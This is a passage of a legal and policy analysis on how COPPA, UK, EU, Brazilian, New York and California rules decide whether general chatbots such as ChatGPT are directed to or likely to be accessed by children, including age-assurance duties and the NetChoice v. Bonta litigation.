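The oldest audience-based rule in American law is the part of COPPA that covers services "directed to children", even if their operators don't know that a particular visitor is a child. The FTC decides whether a service qualifies by weighing all the circumstances, including the factors listed in its regulations: subject matter, visual content, animated characters, child-oriented activities and incentives, music, the age of models, celebrities who appeal to children, language, and advertising that promotes the service or appears on it. The agency also considers "competent and reliable empirical evidence regarding audience composition" and evidence of the intended audience.

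The 2025 amendments added examples of relevant evidence: marketing materials and plans, what the operator tells consumers or other companies, reviews by users or third parties, and the ages of users on similar services. Operators had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the amended regulations.

Many items on the list suit a website with fixed pages but work badly for a chatbot. ChatGPT has no cartoon mascot, and its users choose the subject matter. If a seven-year-old asks for a story about a dragon who is afraid of the dark, ChatGPT produces content and language suited to a child, but it may also draft a commercial lease for somebody else. The FTC could collect thousands of child-oriented conversations from the logs, and OpenAI could respond with far more adult ones. The decision would therefore have to depend mostly on evidence about the audience and marketing.

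The examples added to the amended regulations help the FTC here because they include statements to third parties. According to the notes in Better Internet for Kids, ChatGPT was presented at the April meeting as the number one learning platform in the world, and learning as the most common reason young people use it. OpenAI also described partnerships with governments to bring AI into schools. These statements are weaker evidence because the students may be too old. The Estonian project that OpenAI described involves 16- to 18-year-olds, and ChatGPT for Teens starts at 13, so a company can openly court teenagers without directing its service to "children" as COPPA defines them.

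Evidence about similar services may matter more. The FTC had refused to count evidence about competitors' audiences towards actual knowledge, but the amended regulations let it count towards whether a service is directed to children. A survey finding that 55% of American 11-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion could therefore help show that a new general chatbot is directed to children, even if its operator has never studied its users.

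### Mixed audiences

COPPA also has a "mixed audience" category for services that meet the test for being directed to children but do not target children as their primary audience. A service aimed primarily at children must treat every visitor as a child. A mixed-audience service may instead find out visitors' ages and give COPPA's protections only to those under 13, but, apart from some narrow exceptions, it may not collect personal information from a visitor before finding out their age.

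The 2025 amendments gave this category its own definition. They also clarified that an operator need not ask for a birth date if it uses another method that is reasonably calculated to identify children and is neutral, with no default age and no encouragement to lie about their age. FTC staff advise that a mixed-audience service, unlike a general-audience one, may not turn away visitors under 13, because the service is by definition directed to them.

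A service is "mixed audience" only if it is directed to children under the factors above. Having both adults and children among its users, as ChatGPT does, is not enough. If ChatGPT is not directed to children, it remains a general-audience service and the knowledge test applies. If it is, OpenAI would have to establish ages before collecting personal information, which would be awkward for a product that people can open without an account. Part of Gemini may already count as directed to children, since the regulations can apply to a portion of a service and Google offers parent-managed access specifically to under-13s.

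### Two cases about audience

The FTC's case against Epic Games in December 2022 depended largely on whether its video game *Fortnite* was directed to children. Epic regarded it as a game for teenagers and adults. The FTC pointed to the game's cartoonish graphics, its music and celebrities, licensed toys and costumes, and surveys of players. One survey cited in the complaint found that just over half of American 10- to 12-year-olds played *Fortnite* every week, a higher rate than among teenagers or young adults. Epic agreed to pay $275 million for the alleged COPPA violations, then the largest penalty the FTC had obtained under any of its rules. Because Epic settled, no court decided whether the FTC had weighed the factors correctly.

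The survey in that case measured how many children played, which is m in the formula above, but the FTC still treated it as evidence of who the game was for. The comparison between age groups made it persuasive. A game that is more popular with 11-year-olds than with 20-year-olds probably has a design that appeals to children, whatever share of the players they are. On this reasoning, ChatGPT is in a better position than *Fortnite*. Its use rises steadily through childhood, from 16% of British 8- and 9-year-olds to 60% of 15- to 17-year-olds, which fits a tool that pupils take up as their homework gets harder. The same numbers would be worse for OpenAI under a law that protected everyone under 18, because use is highest among the older teenagers.

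In the 2019 case over YouTube, Google argued that the service was for a general audience. The FTC and the New York attorney general replied that many of its channels were plainly for young children and that Google knew it, because it had promoted YouTube to toy companies such as Mattel and Hasbro as a way to reach them. Google paid $170 million in a settlement. The regulators looked at individual channels rather than children's share of YouTube's total audience, since a nursery-rhyme video was clearly for small children even if most of YouTube was not.

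General chatbots have few parts that correspond to YouTube channels. A homework mode or a library of ready-made characters might qualify, but most use happens in a single text box that looks the same to everyone. Regulators therefore can't assess chatbots channel by channel, as they did with YouTube, and the makeup of the whole audience matters more.

### A percentage or a number?

COPPA sets no percentage at which a service becomes directed to children, though the FTC has considered using one. In 2012 it proposed to cover services likely to attract a disproportionately large percentage of under-13s compared with their share of the population, but it left that wording out of the final rule. In its 2024 proposal it asked whether to exempt operators whose audience analysis found no more than a set percentage of children, but it did not adopt that exemption in 2025.

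The invented services below illustrate the effect of a percentage threshold. One hypothetical test covers any service where at least 20% of users are minors, and another covers any service with at least a million minors.

| Invented service | Users | Minors | Minors' share | Covered at 20%? | Covered at 1 million minors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | 100 million | 4 million | 4% | No | Yes |
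| The same chatbot after its adult users double | 196 million | 4 million | 2% | No | Yes |
| Homework helper | 200,000 | 140,000 | 70% | Yes | No |
| Tax adviser | 5 million | 25,000 | 0.5% | No | No |

The general chatbot has 4 million minors, nearly thirty times as many as the homework helper, but the percentage test excludes them all. When the chatbot gains adult users, its share of minors halves, even though the same minors still use it and are no safer. A company could lower its share on purpose by counting office subscriptions as part of the same service, or by running a promotion for pensioners. Lowering the threshold would help only until enough adults joined to bring the share below it again. If the leaked estimate is right, a 20% threshold would also exclude the real ChatGPT, which about 100 million minors use each week.

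The share of minors is still worth considering because it is a good guide to how many adults a protection would restrict. If the general chatbot gave all its users a teenager's version, it would restrict 24 adults for each minor it protected. The homework helper would restrict fewer than one adult for every two minors. COPPA uses audience in a similar way, requiring a service aimed primarily at children to treat every user as a child but letting a mixed-audience service sort its visitors. The share is therefore useful for choosing between sorting users and protecting everyone, but much less useful for deciding whether the minors on a service should have any protection at all.

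The number of minors who use a product is a better basis for that decision than their share of its users, because the harm it can do to minors depends on how many use it and how dangerous it is to each. Large services can also spread a fixed cost over many children, so it makes sense to demand more of them. If a safe system of parental controls and crisis alerts cost $2 million a year to run, again an invented figure, that would be 50 cents per minor for the general chatbot, about $14 for the homework helper and $80 for the tax adviser. The European Union's Digital Services Act uses an absolute number in a similar way, imposing its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

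A threshold based only on the number of minors has two serious defects. It exempts small services that may be worse for each child, such as a companion app with 50,000 lonely teenagers on it. It also barely distinguishes between the largest companies' products, because any product with hundreds of millions of users, even a map or weather app, will have a million minors among them. The threshold would then in effect be a rule about company size. Legislators can reduce both problems by covering services that meet either a number or a share threshold and by matching the duties to the risk, so that a weather app has few obligations. The UK's Online Safety Act is more flexible because it refers to a "significant number" of children, a phrase that regulators have to interpret.

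### Who should have to produce the figures

Either test requires a count of minors. Charities, pollsters and regulators currently do most of this counting, and they can find out how many children use a product but have to guess at its total audience. JCOTS describes this as an information asymmetry: companies hold the data, while governments gather their own slowly and indirectly. It lists the lack of public data among the reasons social media policy came late and recommends that chatbot legislation require transparency.

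OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that already makes age estimates for individual accounts. OpenAI could add these up and publish an estimate of how many minors use its chatbot.

The number of accounts with teenage settings would not be an accurate count of minors. OpenAI told the April meeting that an account goes into teen settings when the system cannot make a good estimate of age, so some of those accounts belong to adults. Even a model that always gave an answer would produce a misleading total when minors are a small part of the audience. If the invented chatbot with 100 million users and 4 million minors had a model that correctly flagged 90% of minors and wrongly flagged 5% of adults, it would flag 3.6 million minors and 4.8 million adults. That is 8.4% of all users, more than double the true share. A company that knows its error rates can correct for this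 by subtracting the rate of wrongly flagged adults from the flagged share, then dividing by the difference between the rates at which it flags minors and adults.

(0.084 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.04

The company would have to measure the error rates honestly, on accounts whose owners' ages it had confirmed in some other way. Its data would also have gaps that no formula can fix. Common Sense Media found that 26% of young AI users used AI on a shared family device, where a parent and two children may share one account. Visitors without an account may leave almost no data to work with.

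Providers also have a reason to report low numbers if high ones bring new duties, so a regulator should not rely on their figures alone. The most practical arrangement is probably to require large providers to publish estimates of how many of their users are under 13, 13 to 15, and 16 or 17, with the method and error rates, and to have a regulator check them against an independent panel such as Ofcom's. The Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to publish their average monthly users in the EU every six months, but not broken down by age. A start-up with a few thousand users could be exempted, since it has no reliable way to make the estimate and its numbers would matter less.

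Until such figures exist, a provider that disputes the surveys should have to produce better evidence. Outsiders can already detect millions of children's visits to ChatGPT, but only the company holds the logs, so it is fair to ask it to explain why an outside estimate is wrong.

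## When is a service likely to be accessed by children?

Under a likely-access standard, a company must work out whether minors use its service, record its reasons and defend them if a regulator disagrees. The United Kingdom has the most developed version of this standard. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, uses it to decide which services must take special care with children's data. Ofcom uses a similar test for services that might show children harmful content. In both tests, a child is anyone under 18.

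### How the Information Commissioner decides

The ICO's Children's Code is a statutory code of practice that took effect in September 2020, and companies had a year to conform. Its standards include high privacy settings by default. The ICO considers breaches of the Code when deciding whether a company has broken data protection law, though a breach is not an offence in itself. In September 2022 the ICO clarified that even adult-only services fall under the Code if a significant number of children are likely to use them.

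The ICO's *‘Likely to be accessed’ by children* suggests evidence for a provider to consider:

- whether anything effective, such as robust age assurance, stops children from getting in
- how many children use the service, and what proportion they are of its UK users or of all UK children
- research on the service's users, whether the provider commissioned it or somebody else published it
- advertising aimed at children, and complaints from parents or others about underage users
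- content and design that appeal to children, such as cartoons, music, rewards or celebrities
- whether children use similar services
- the provider's business model and how it markets the service

No factor is decisive, and the list is not exhaustive. The ICO sets a low bar for a "significant number of children". The number must be more than "de minimis", or trivial, but it need not be large or make up a substantial share of users. The general chatbot with 4 million minors among 100 million users, which fell outside the invented 20% test, would almost certainly meet this one.

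The ICO considered giving companies a numerical threshold but preferred a list of factors, according to the impact assessment for its *Likely to be accessed guidance*. It reasoned that what counts as a significant number of children depends on a service's size and the risks of its data processing. The guidance includes figures in invented case studies, but the ICO warns companies not to treat them as benchmarks.

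| Invented service | UK users per month | Evidence about minors | Likely to be accessed by children? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating site popular with young adults | 2 million | Over 50,000 users aged 15 to 17 | Yes |
| Dating site for over-50s | 200,000 | Under 20 underage visitors | No |
| Social media service with an 18+ rule | Over 300,000 | Software flags 1–3% of logged-in users as underage | Yes |
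| Pornography site with robust age checks | Not stated | 8,000 children reach the age check but get no further | No |

Minors make up about 2.5% of the first dating site's users and less than 0.01% of the second's. Any dividing line would have to fall between 0.01% and 1%, and a company would be unwise to rely on it because the ICO expects more caution from riskier services.

A provider that finds its adult service is likely to attract children can either apply the Code's standards to everyone, in proportion to the risk, or use age assurance to keep children out. Neither option has to be onerous. In another of the case studies, a sewing site concludes that some pupils probably use it for school, but decides it has nothing more to do because its privacy settings are already high by default. A low threshold therefore covers many harmless services, such as weather apps, without requiring much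 of them.

The ICO also expects a provider to write down its conclusion and keep it under review, and says it will consider the provider's efforts before acting against it. A provider that investigated carefully and got the answer wrong is therefore better off than one that never looked, whereas under COPPA the one that never looked would often be safer.

### Ofcom's two stages

The Online Safety Act 2023 turns the same idea into a formal procedure, the "children's access assessment". Providers of search services and of user-to-user services, where people can encounter what other users post, had to complete their first assessment by 16 April 2025. A company with several services must assess each one separately, according to Ofcom's *Children's access assessment tool*.

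In the first stage, the provider considers whether children can normally access the service. Under Ofcom's *Children's Access Assessments Guidance*, the provider can answer "no" only if it uses age verification or age estimation and children are not normally able to access the service as a result. An 18+ rule in the terms of service isn't enough, and self-declaration doesn't count as age verification or age estimation under the Act.

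At the second stage, a service meets the "child user condition" in UK Parliament's *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) if a significant number of its users are children, or if it is "of a kind likely to attract" them in significant numbers. The first test depends on evidence about who actually uses the service, whatever audience the company intended. The second can apply to a new service with hardly any users. Ofcom suggests considering whether the service benefits children, whether its content or design appeals to them, and whether they are part of its commercial strategy. As with the ICO, a number can be significant in itself or as a proportion of the service's UK users, and Ofcom sets no figure.

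A provider whose service meets the condition must assess the risks to children and put safety measures in place. Ofcom's *Children's access assessment duties under the Online Safety Act* explains that a provider whose service doesn't meet it must record the steps it took and its detailed evidence. That provider must also repeat the assessment within 12 months, or sooner, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke, if it makes a relevant change to the design, its age checks become less effective, or the number of children using the service rises significantly. If a provider fails to carry out its first assessment, the Act treats the service as likely to be accessed by children.

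### The chatbots that the Online Safety Act covers

Ofcom's test applies only to services within the Act, which Parliament designed for social media and search engines. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) identifies three ways a chatbot service can fall within the Act. It is a user-to-user service if users can share its output with each other, chat with it in a group, or publish their own chatbots for others to use. It is a search service if it searches more than one website or database. If it can generate pornographic images, video or audio, a separate part of the Act requires highly effective age checks.

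A chatbot that does none of these things is outside the Act, as Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) confirms. Oddly, a chatbot that looks up train times on the live web is a regulated search service, while one that talks to a lonely teenager for three hours may not be regulated at all if it cannot search the web and has no way to share the conversation. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all search the web, so the Act covers them at least in part. It is less clear how far the Act's search duties extend to answers a chatbot writes without searching.

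The ICO's Code covers online services generally, so a standalone chatbot that falls outside Ofcom's rules must still take care with children's data. The Code doesn't replace those rules, though, because it is mainly about what a company does with a child's words and much less about the chatbot's replies.

### What the government did about the rest in 2026

The gap became a political problem after users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised fake images of women and children. Ofcom could investigate X, the social network where people shared the images, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way. In February 2026, Prime Minister Keir Starmer promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's rules on illegal content, according to DW.

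On 18 March the House of Lords approved amendments that would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, but the government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act (RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026)). The government's approach prevailed in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April and gave ministers the power to bring more chatbots under the illegal-content rules. The Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act, also passed into law at the end of April, gave them powers to restrict children's use of online services.

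In June the UK government set out plans to bar under-18s from chatbots that mainly offer sexualised content. Other chatbots would not be allowed to offer children features that enable sexually explicit conversation or role-play. The law firm CMS (2026) reports that the government also wants effective age assurance to enforce these rules. If it requires this, a mainstream provider with an adult mode will need to know which users are minors, whatever its access assessment concludes.

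The first detailed proposals came on 8 December 2026, when ministers opened a consultation on chatbots that the Act doesn't cover. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and regulations are to follow later that year. The proposals could also cover image, video and audio generators, and tools that act on a user's behalf. Once a service is fully in scope, Ofcom could fine its provider up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (DCMS, the culture and digital department, *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots*, 2026).

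These proposals concern illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and the encouragement of suicide. They protect adults as well as children, so they do not give minors heightened protection, and they alone would not require a standalone chatbot to carry out a children's access assessment. This matters for material that is legal but harmful to children. Advice that promotes an eating disorder is often legal, though it is one of the Act's main categories of content harmful to children. A chatbot covered only by the illegal-content rules might have no specific duty to keep such advice from a thirteen-year-old.

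### Applying the British factors to a general chatbot

ChatGPT is clearly likely to be accessed by children. A rough estimate from Ofcom's tracking data was that about 3.4 million children aged 8 to 17 visit it in a month and make up around 18% of its British audience. That share is seven times the share of minors on the ICO's hypothetical dating site, and the number of children is nearly 70 times as high. Ofcom's newer *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, also supports this, and puts use by adults lower, at two-thirds.

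The other factors matter less for a chatbot than for a game, but they are still relevant. A text box has no mascot or theme tune and lacks most of the other usual signs of appeal to children, but a service can also attract children by being useful. Ofcom's factor about benefits applies well to homework help, such as explaining quadratic equations as many times as a fourteen-year-old needs the night before a test. Marketing is also a factor, which matters for ChatGPT for Teens and Google's parent-managed accounts.

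A provider's own records are probably the best evidence of whether children use its service. The ICO's examples of useful data include information from age-profiling tools. In its hypothetical example of a social media service, the provider concludes that children use the service largely because its own software flagged them. A company that runs an age-prediction model on its accounts already has this kind of evidence, as does one whose support staff keep receiving emails from parents about accounts their children opened. The company doesn't need to know which users are minors, because an estimate of their number is enough for this test.

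A minimum age in the terms of service does almost nothing to show that children are unlikely to access a service. A minimum of 13 counts against the provider, because British law defines a child as anyone under 18 and the terms therefore allow children to use the service. An 18+ rule is at least consistent with an adult audience, but a provider can rely on it only if it enforces the rule with effective age checks. Otherwise, the provider must look at who actually uses the service.

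Claude is a harder case than the other well-known chatbots, because its terms required users to be 18 when Pew's survey found that 3% of American teenagers had used it. Britain has about 4 million people aged 13 to 17. If they used Claude at the same rate, roughly 120,000 would have tried it, more than twice the number of minors on the ICO's dating site. The comparison is loose, because the Claude figure counts anyone who ever used the service and the dating site figure counts monthly users. But 120,000 would be hard to dismiss as trivial, and a capable general chatbot is plainly "of a kind" that attracts pupils.

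A provider might conclude that children are not likely to access a chatbot sold only to employers, with accounts that a company creates for its staff. It would have few users under 18 beyond some apprentices, no marketing to families and no public sign-up. It is difficult to honestly reach the same conclusion for a general chatbot that is open to the public.

### California, the EU and Brazil

Legislators elsewhere have borrowed the idea with different wording, and the differences decide how much a chatbot provider must do.

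| Law | Test | Status in December 2026 | Does it reach general chatbots? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Children's Code | "likely to be accessed by children" | In force since September 2020 | Yes |
| UK Online Safety Act | A significant number of child users, or a service of a kind likely to attract them | In force; first assessments were due in April 2025 | If they search, allow sharing or generate pornography |
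| California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act | "reasonable to expect" that children would access it, based on six indicators | Signed in 2022; courts still block parts of it | Yes, if the business is large enough |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 28 | "accessible to minors" | In force since February 2024; guidelines date from July 2025 | Only if they are online platforms |
| Brazil's Law 15.211 | Aimed at minors, or likely to be accessed by them | Signed in September 2025; in force since March 2026 | Probably |

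California's legislature copied the British phrase but replaced the open list of factors with six fixed indicators. The Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026), a federal appeals court's opinion on the law, quotes them in full. A service qualifies if:

- COPPA would treat it as directed to children
- reliable evidence shows that a significant number of children routinely use it
- it carries advertisements marketed to children
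- it is substantially similar to a service that a significant number of children routinely use
- its design has elements known to interest children
- the company's internal research finds that a significant amount of its audience is children

The court read any one of the six indicators as sufficient. A company that avoids studying its own audience might escape the last indicator, but it could still meet the second through outside evidence, or the fourth if a rival service is popular with children. If the leaked estimate of 100 million weekly minors came from OpenAI's own research, ChatGPT would probably meet the last indicator as well.

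The EU's Digital Services Act uses the phrase "accessible to minors" rather than "likely to be accessed", and its explanatory text gives the phrase a narrower meaning than the literal one, which would cover almost anything on the open web. A platform is accessible to minors if its terms allow them, if it is directed at them or predominantly used by them, or if the provider is otherwise aware that some of its users are minors. Under that last condition, the provider doesn't need to know which users are minors, whereas COPPA's knowledge test requires knowledge about a particular child. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of July 2025 add that a provider cannot rely on terms that exclude minors if it takes no effective measures to keep them out.

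Article 28 applies only to online platforms, which store what users provide and disseminate it to the public. A private conversation with a chatbot doesn't easily fit that definition, though a public library of user-made characters might. The article's wording on access by minors would easily cover ChatGPT, so the dispute is about whether ChatGPT is an online platform. Article 28 also does not require platforms to process extra personal data to find out whether a user is a minor.

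Brazil's law, known as the ECA Digital, is broader. It covers information technology products and services aimed at children and adolescents or likely to be accessed by them. Its criteria for likely access are a sufficient probability of use and attractiveness, considerable ease of access, and a significant degree of risk to minors' privacy, safety or development. A free general chatbot easily meets the first two. The third makes risk part of the definition, whereas the ICO considers risk when it judges what number of child users is significant. The law gives services for social interaction and large-scale sharing between users as particular examples of risk, and a chatbot provider could argue that its product is neither. Brazil's data protection authority enforces the law, with fines of up to 10% of a group's Brazilian revenue, capped at 50 million reais per violation.

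### Enforcement against other services

So far, regulators have rarely had to argue over what "significant" means. The main British cases involve companies that set a minimum age and did little to enforce it.

In February 2026 the ICO fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. Imgur's terms said that under-13s needed a parent's supervision, but the company had no way of checking ages, processed young children's data without a parent's consent and never assessed the risks to children. MediaLab accepted the ICO's provisional findings. It had already blocked British users, adults as well as children, in September 2025, and it committed to fixing the problems if it restored access.

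Later that month the ICO fined Reddit £14.47 million. Reddit's terms banned children under 13, but the company had no robust age checks, so it lacked a lawful basis for handling the data of those who used the site anyway. It also had not done an assessment focused on risks to children before January 2025. In July 2025 Reddit introduced age checks for mature content and began asking new users to declare their age, which the ICO still considered too easy to evade. Reddit said it would appeal, arguing that the regulator wanted it to collect more private information about its users.

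Both penalties were imposed under data protection law, and the Code is a guide to what that law requires. They are directly relevant to chatbots with a minimum age of 13, because the ICO treated not enforcing an age rule as part of the failure. An earlier and better-known fine of £12.7 million against TikTok in 2023 concerned events before the Code took effect. TikTok appealed against that fine too.

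Ofcom's early fines mostly involved pornography, where the Act requires highly effective age checks. In December 2025 it fined AVS Group, which ran 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate checks and £50,000 for failing to answer a request for information. In the EU, the Commission opened proceedings in May 2025 against Pornhub, Stripchat, XNXX and XVideos, partly under Article 28. These sites were presented as adults-only, but visitors could enter by clicking a button to say they were over 18. It is hard to tell from pornography cases where the threshold lies for a service that is good for children in some respects and bad in others. California had imposed no comparable penalties, because injunctions had blocked its law from the start.

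Fines are also a poor measure of whether children are safer. On 3 November 2026 Baroness Keeley, who chairs the Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry, reminded witnesses that Ofcom had recently found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties came into force. Nine months is a short time for a law of this size, but a well-drafted test for which services children are likely to access achieves nothing unless the duties it triggers change what children see.

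### Vagueness and the pressure to check ages

Companies complain that they cannot tell in advance how many children are "significant". CIPL (2023), an industry-backed think tank on data policy, told the ICO that requiring providers to work through the factors in every case would be disproportionate, especially for essential services. The ICO's position is that a fixed number would be inflexible and that companies should match the effort of the assessment to the risk. This is reasonable for a pornography site or a sewing shop, but a mid-sized service with a moderate number of teenagers has to guess, and a small company's lawyer will usually advise it to assume that it is covered. The vagueness matters much less for general chatbots, because the leading products are nowhere near the borderline.

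Critics also argue that the standard pushes companies to check everybody's age. If a company can avoid the standard only by showing that children cannot use its service, it has to check adults' ages too. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, says that California's law would force companies to collect sensitive documents from users of every age (NetChoice's account of its lawsuit). The think tank ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) also criticizes proposals for chatbots, arguing that age verification and bans cut children off from the technology's benefits without targeting its risks.

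Both the ICO and California let a company skip age checks if it gives the protections to everyone. How well this works depends on the protection. Adults lose almost nothing if a service turns off location tracking for all users. But they would lose a great deal if a chatbot refused to discuss sex, drugs or suicide with anyone because some of its users are fourteen. The British and Californian codes deal mainly with data, where protecting everyone is realistic. Applied to content, the same option could in effect pressure companies to check ages.

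### NetChoice v. Bonta

The free-speech objection has been litigated at greatest length in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the challenge to California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. NetChoice sued in December 2022, before the act took effect, and a federal judge in California blocked all of it in September 2023. In August 2024 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of that order. It kept the block on a requirement that companies write reports on how their services might harm children, reasoning that the requirement would probably compel companies to express opinions about lawful content.

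NetChoice then challenged the definition, arguing that a company must evaluate its service's content to decide whether children are likely to use the service, so every duty in the act depends on content. American courts rarely uphold laws that regulate speech because of its content. In March 2025 the judge accepted NetChoice's argument and blocked the whole act again.

On 12 March 2026 the Ninth Circuit reversed that part of the decision. It pointed out that a company can count its young users from audience data without judging anything it publishes. California had given the examples of the taxi service Lyft, the ticket seller Ticketmaster and the payment service PayPal, which children might use but which are not mainly in the business of speech. The indicators about advertising and design might require a company to review its content, but a company that already meets the audience indicator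 does not have to consider them.

The reasoning depended heavily on NetChoice's having brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a law in general rather than as it applies to a particular company. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a challenger must set out the law's full range of uses and show that the unconstitutional ones substantially outweigh the rest. The Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice had concentrated on companies that publish content and had not done this. It did not hold that the definition is constitutional for every business, so a chatbot provider could still bring its own case. The provider would have a better argument than Lyft, because a chatbot's main product is words.

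The court also lifted the block on California's age-estimation rule, which requires companies to estimate users' ages with reasonable certainty or give children's privacy protections to everyone. It noted that the rule does not restrict content on its face, and that the state had offered evidence of age-estimation methods that need no extra data. It sent the question back to the trial judge for a fuller record.

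NetChoice won its vagueness challenge because of the wording of the law's duties, not its definition of who is covered. Four limits on the use of data and a ban on manipulative design used phrases such as "materially detrimental" to a child's "well-being" and "best interests of children". The court accepted that some harms are obvious, such as using a child's data to connect her with an abuser, but found no guidance on sleep loss, distraction or hurt feelings. This is a problem for regulating chatbots through a general duty of care, since much of the concern about them involves lost sleep, dependence and unhappiness. California's newer chatbot laws avoid some of the problem by specifying conduct, such as a two-hour daily limit. *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity*, an analysis by EPIC, a privacy group that supported the state, argues that legislators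 could delete the vague phrases and keep most of the substance. It notes that similar codes in Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina do not use them.

Both sides called the ruling a victory, and both had grounds. NetChoice counts five of the six provisions at issue as still blocked, which is right if each data limit counts separately, with age estimation as the sixth. But the act as a whole is no longer blocked, and its definition survived. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, expected the revived rules on age estimation and default privacy settings to be the main new burdens on companies. It also warned that the act might stay unenforced for some time, because California had agreed to a temporary stay the last time NetChoice renewed its challenge. The March 2026 opinion is the latest ruling in NetChoice's timeline of the case, which is now back before the trial judge.

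A second case with the same name concerns SB 976, California's law on addictive social media feeds. In August 2026 a different federal judge refused to block the law, reasoning that a personalised feed reflects users' interests and is not the company's speech (Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). That reasoning applies less clearly to chatbots, because they compose their replies rather than arrange other people's posts.

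## Can the law require age checks or protect everyone instead?

A likely-access test still requires someone to decide whether children probably use a service. That is easy to decide about ChatGPT. In 2026, New York and California enacted laws that don't require this decision. Under these laws, a provider that has not established a user's age must withhold certain features or apply a child's protections, even if children are unlikely to use the service.

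### New York's S9051B

The enacted text of the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features. An operator may provide them to a user in New York only if the user is not a "covered minor", meaning someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, and the operator has used a permitted method to determine this. The first condition alone would not restrict an operator that knew nothing about its users, so the second is needed to make operators check. Until an operator has checked, it may not lawfully provide the features to any user in New York, including adults.

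Some of the twelve are things few adults want from a chatbot, such as promoting suicide or encouraging the user to keep secrets. Others are common conversational habits: flattery, personal opinions, posing as a human character, and unprompted questions about the user's feelings. The chatbot also may not use health information or other personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session.

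New York's statute lets a provider skip age checks if it removes all twelve features for New Yorkers. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the same choice. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that providers will have to verify users, which is stricter than the statute.

The age-check mandate and the actual-knowledge standard fit together better than The Business Council, a business lobby, suggested when it called them contradictory in an earlier version (*S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*). If a sixteen-year-old gets past a permitted check and the operator has no other sign of her age, the operator has met both conditions and broken no law. If her mother then writes in to report her age, the operator knows she is a minor and must withdraw the features. The knowledge standard protects an operator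 that made an honest mistake, but not one that never checked.

The permitted methods come from another New York law, the SAFE for Kids Act of 2024, which restricts personalised social media feeds. The attorney general's rules under that act take effect on 25 January 2027, and S9051B starts on 1 January. For the 24 days in between, S9051B has its own interim requirements, unless the attorney general issues chatbot rules sooner:

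- The method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little information as is reasonable.
- The operator may rely on self-declaration only when a user claims to be a minor. A user's claim to be an adult does not count.
- The operator must offer more than one method. At least one must either avoid government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator, for example by having an outside company check a passport and pass on only the result.

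A separate clause, which does not expire in January, requires the operator to use the information for nothing else and to delete it immediately after the attempt, unless New York or federal law requires otherwise. That exception could matter because, according to Inside Privacy, the SAFE rules require social media operators to keep a record of each attempt, its date and the resulting age status for at least five years. If that duty carries over to chatbots, a company would presumably delete the photograph but keep the record.

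Once the SAFE rules apply, an operator can use facial or other age estimation, age inference or age verification, according to ZwillGen's *New York's Final Rules for Kids Set a New Benchmark* (2026). An accredited outside body must certify each method every year. The rules limit how often a method may mistake minors for adults, from 1% for children aged 8 to 13 up to 15% for 17-year-olds. They don't limit how often it may turn adults away, which gives companies a reason to prefer strict methods, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *As Age Assurance Moves Into Practice*. The institute adds that companies generally don't have to offer a choice of methods, although those that use government identification must usually offer an alternative. New Yorkers may therefore have fewer ways to prove their age to a chatbot once the rules apply.

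Only the attorney general can sue under S9051B. The maximum civil penalty is $25,000 per violation, and a court can also order the company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

### California's SB 1119

Official descriptions of SB 1119 (Adam's Law) differ on whether it requires age checks. According to a June 2026 committee analysis from the California Legislature, operators could either verify ages or apply the child protections to everyone. *A Victory for Children*, the California Senate press release from the bill's authors after the final vote, lists "mandatory age assurance" among the requirements.

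The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, keeps the choice. An operator must do one of two things:

- It can determine a user's age from the AB 1043 signal or, if that fails, by the method in California's addictive-feeds law, SB 976, under which a company must reasonably determine that a user is not a minor.
- It can apply the child protections to all users. In that case it may not change the default settings that normally only a parent can change, unless it has actual knowledge that the user is not a child.

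The committee analysis describes the law correctly. The press release is wrong about the wording but close to right about what will happen to a general chatbot. Under the second option, the default settings block push notifications, switch off memory and cap use at two hours a day. A programmer who uses a chatbot all day would soon reach the limit, and could lift it only by convincing the operator that she is an adult. For her, the second option becomes an age check that she has to ask for. The exception for known adults covers only the default settings, so an operator that takes this option must still try to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest or diagnosing an illness for "all users".

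AB 1043 requires an app provider to request the age signal even if it chooses to protect everyone, so the provider would still learn its users' ages.

A provider that bans under-18s avoids most of SB 1119's duties, but a sentence in its terms of service is not enough. It must still comply with the section on age and publish a description of how it does so.

Public prosecutors can sue for penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child who suffers actual harm can also sue, but only over failures in the protections, such as a missing crisis referral, and not over a failure to check ages. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress.

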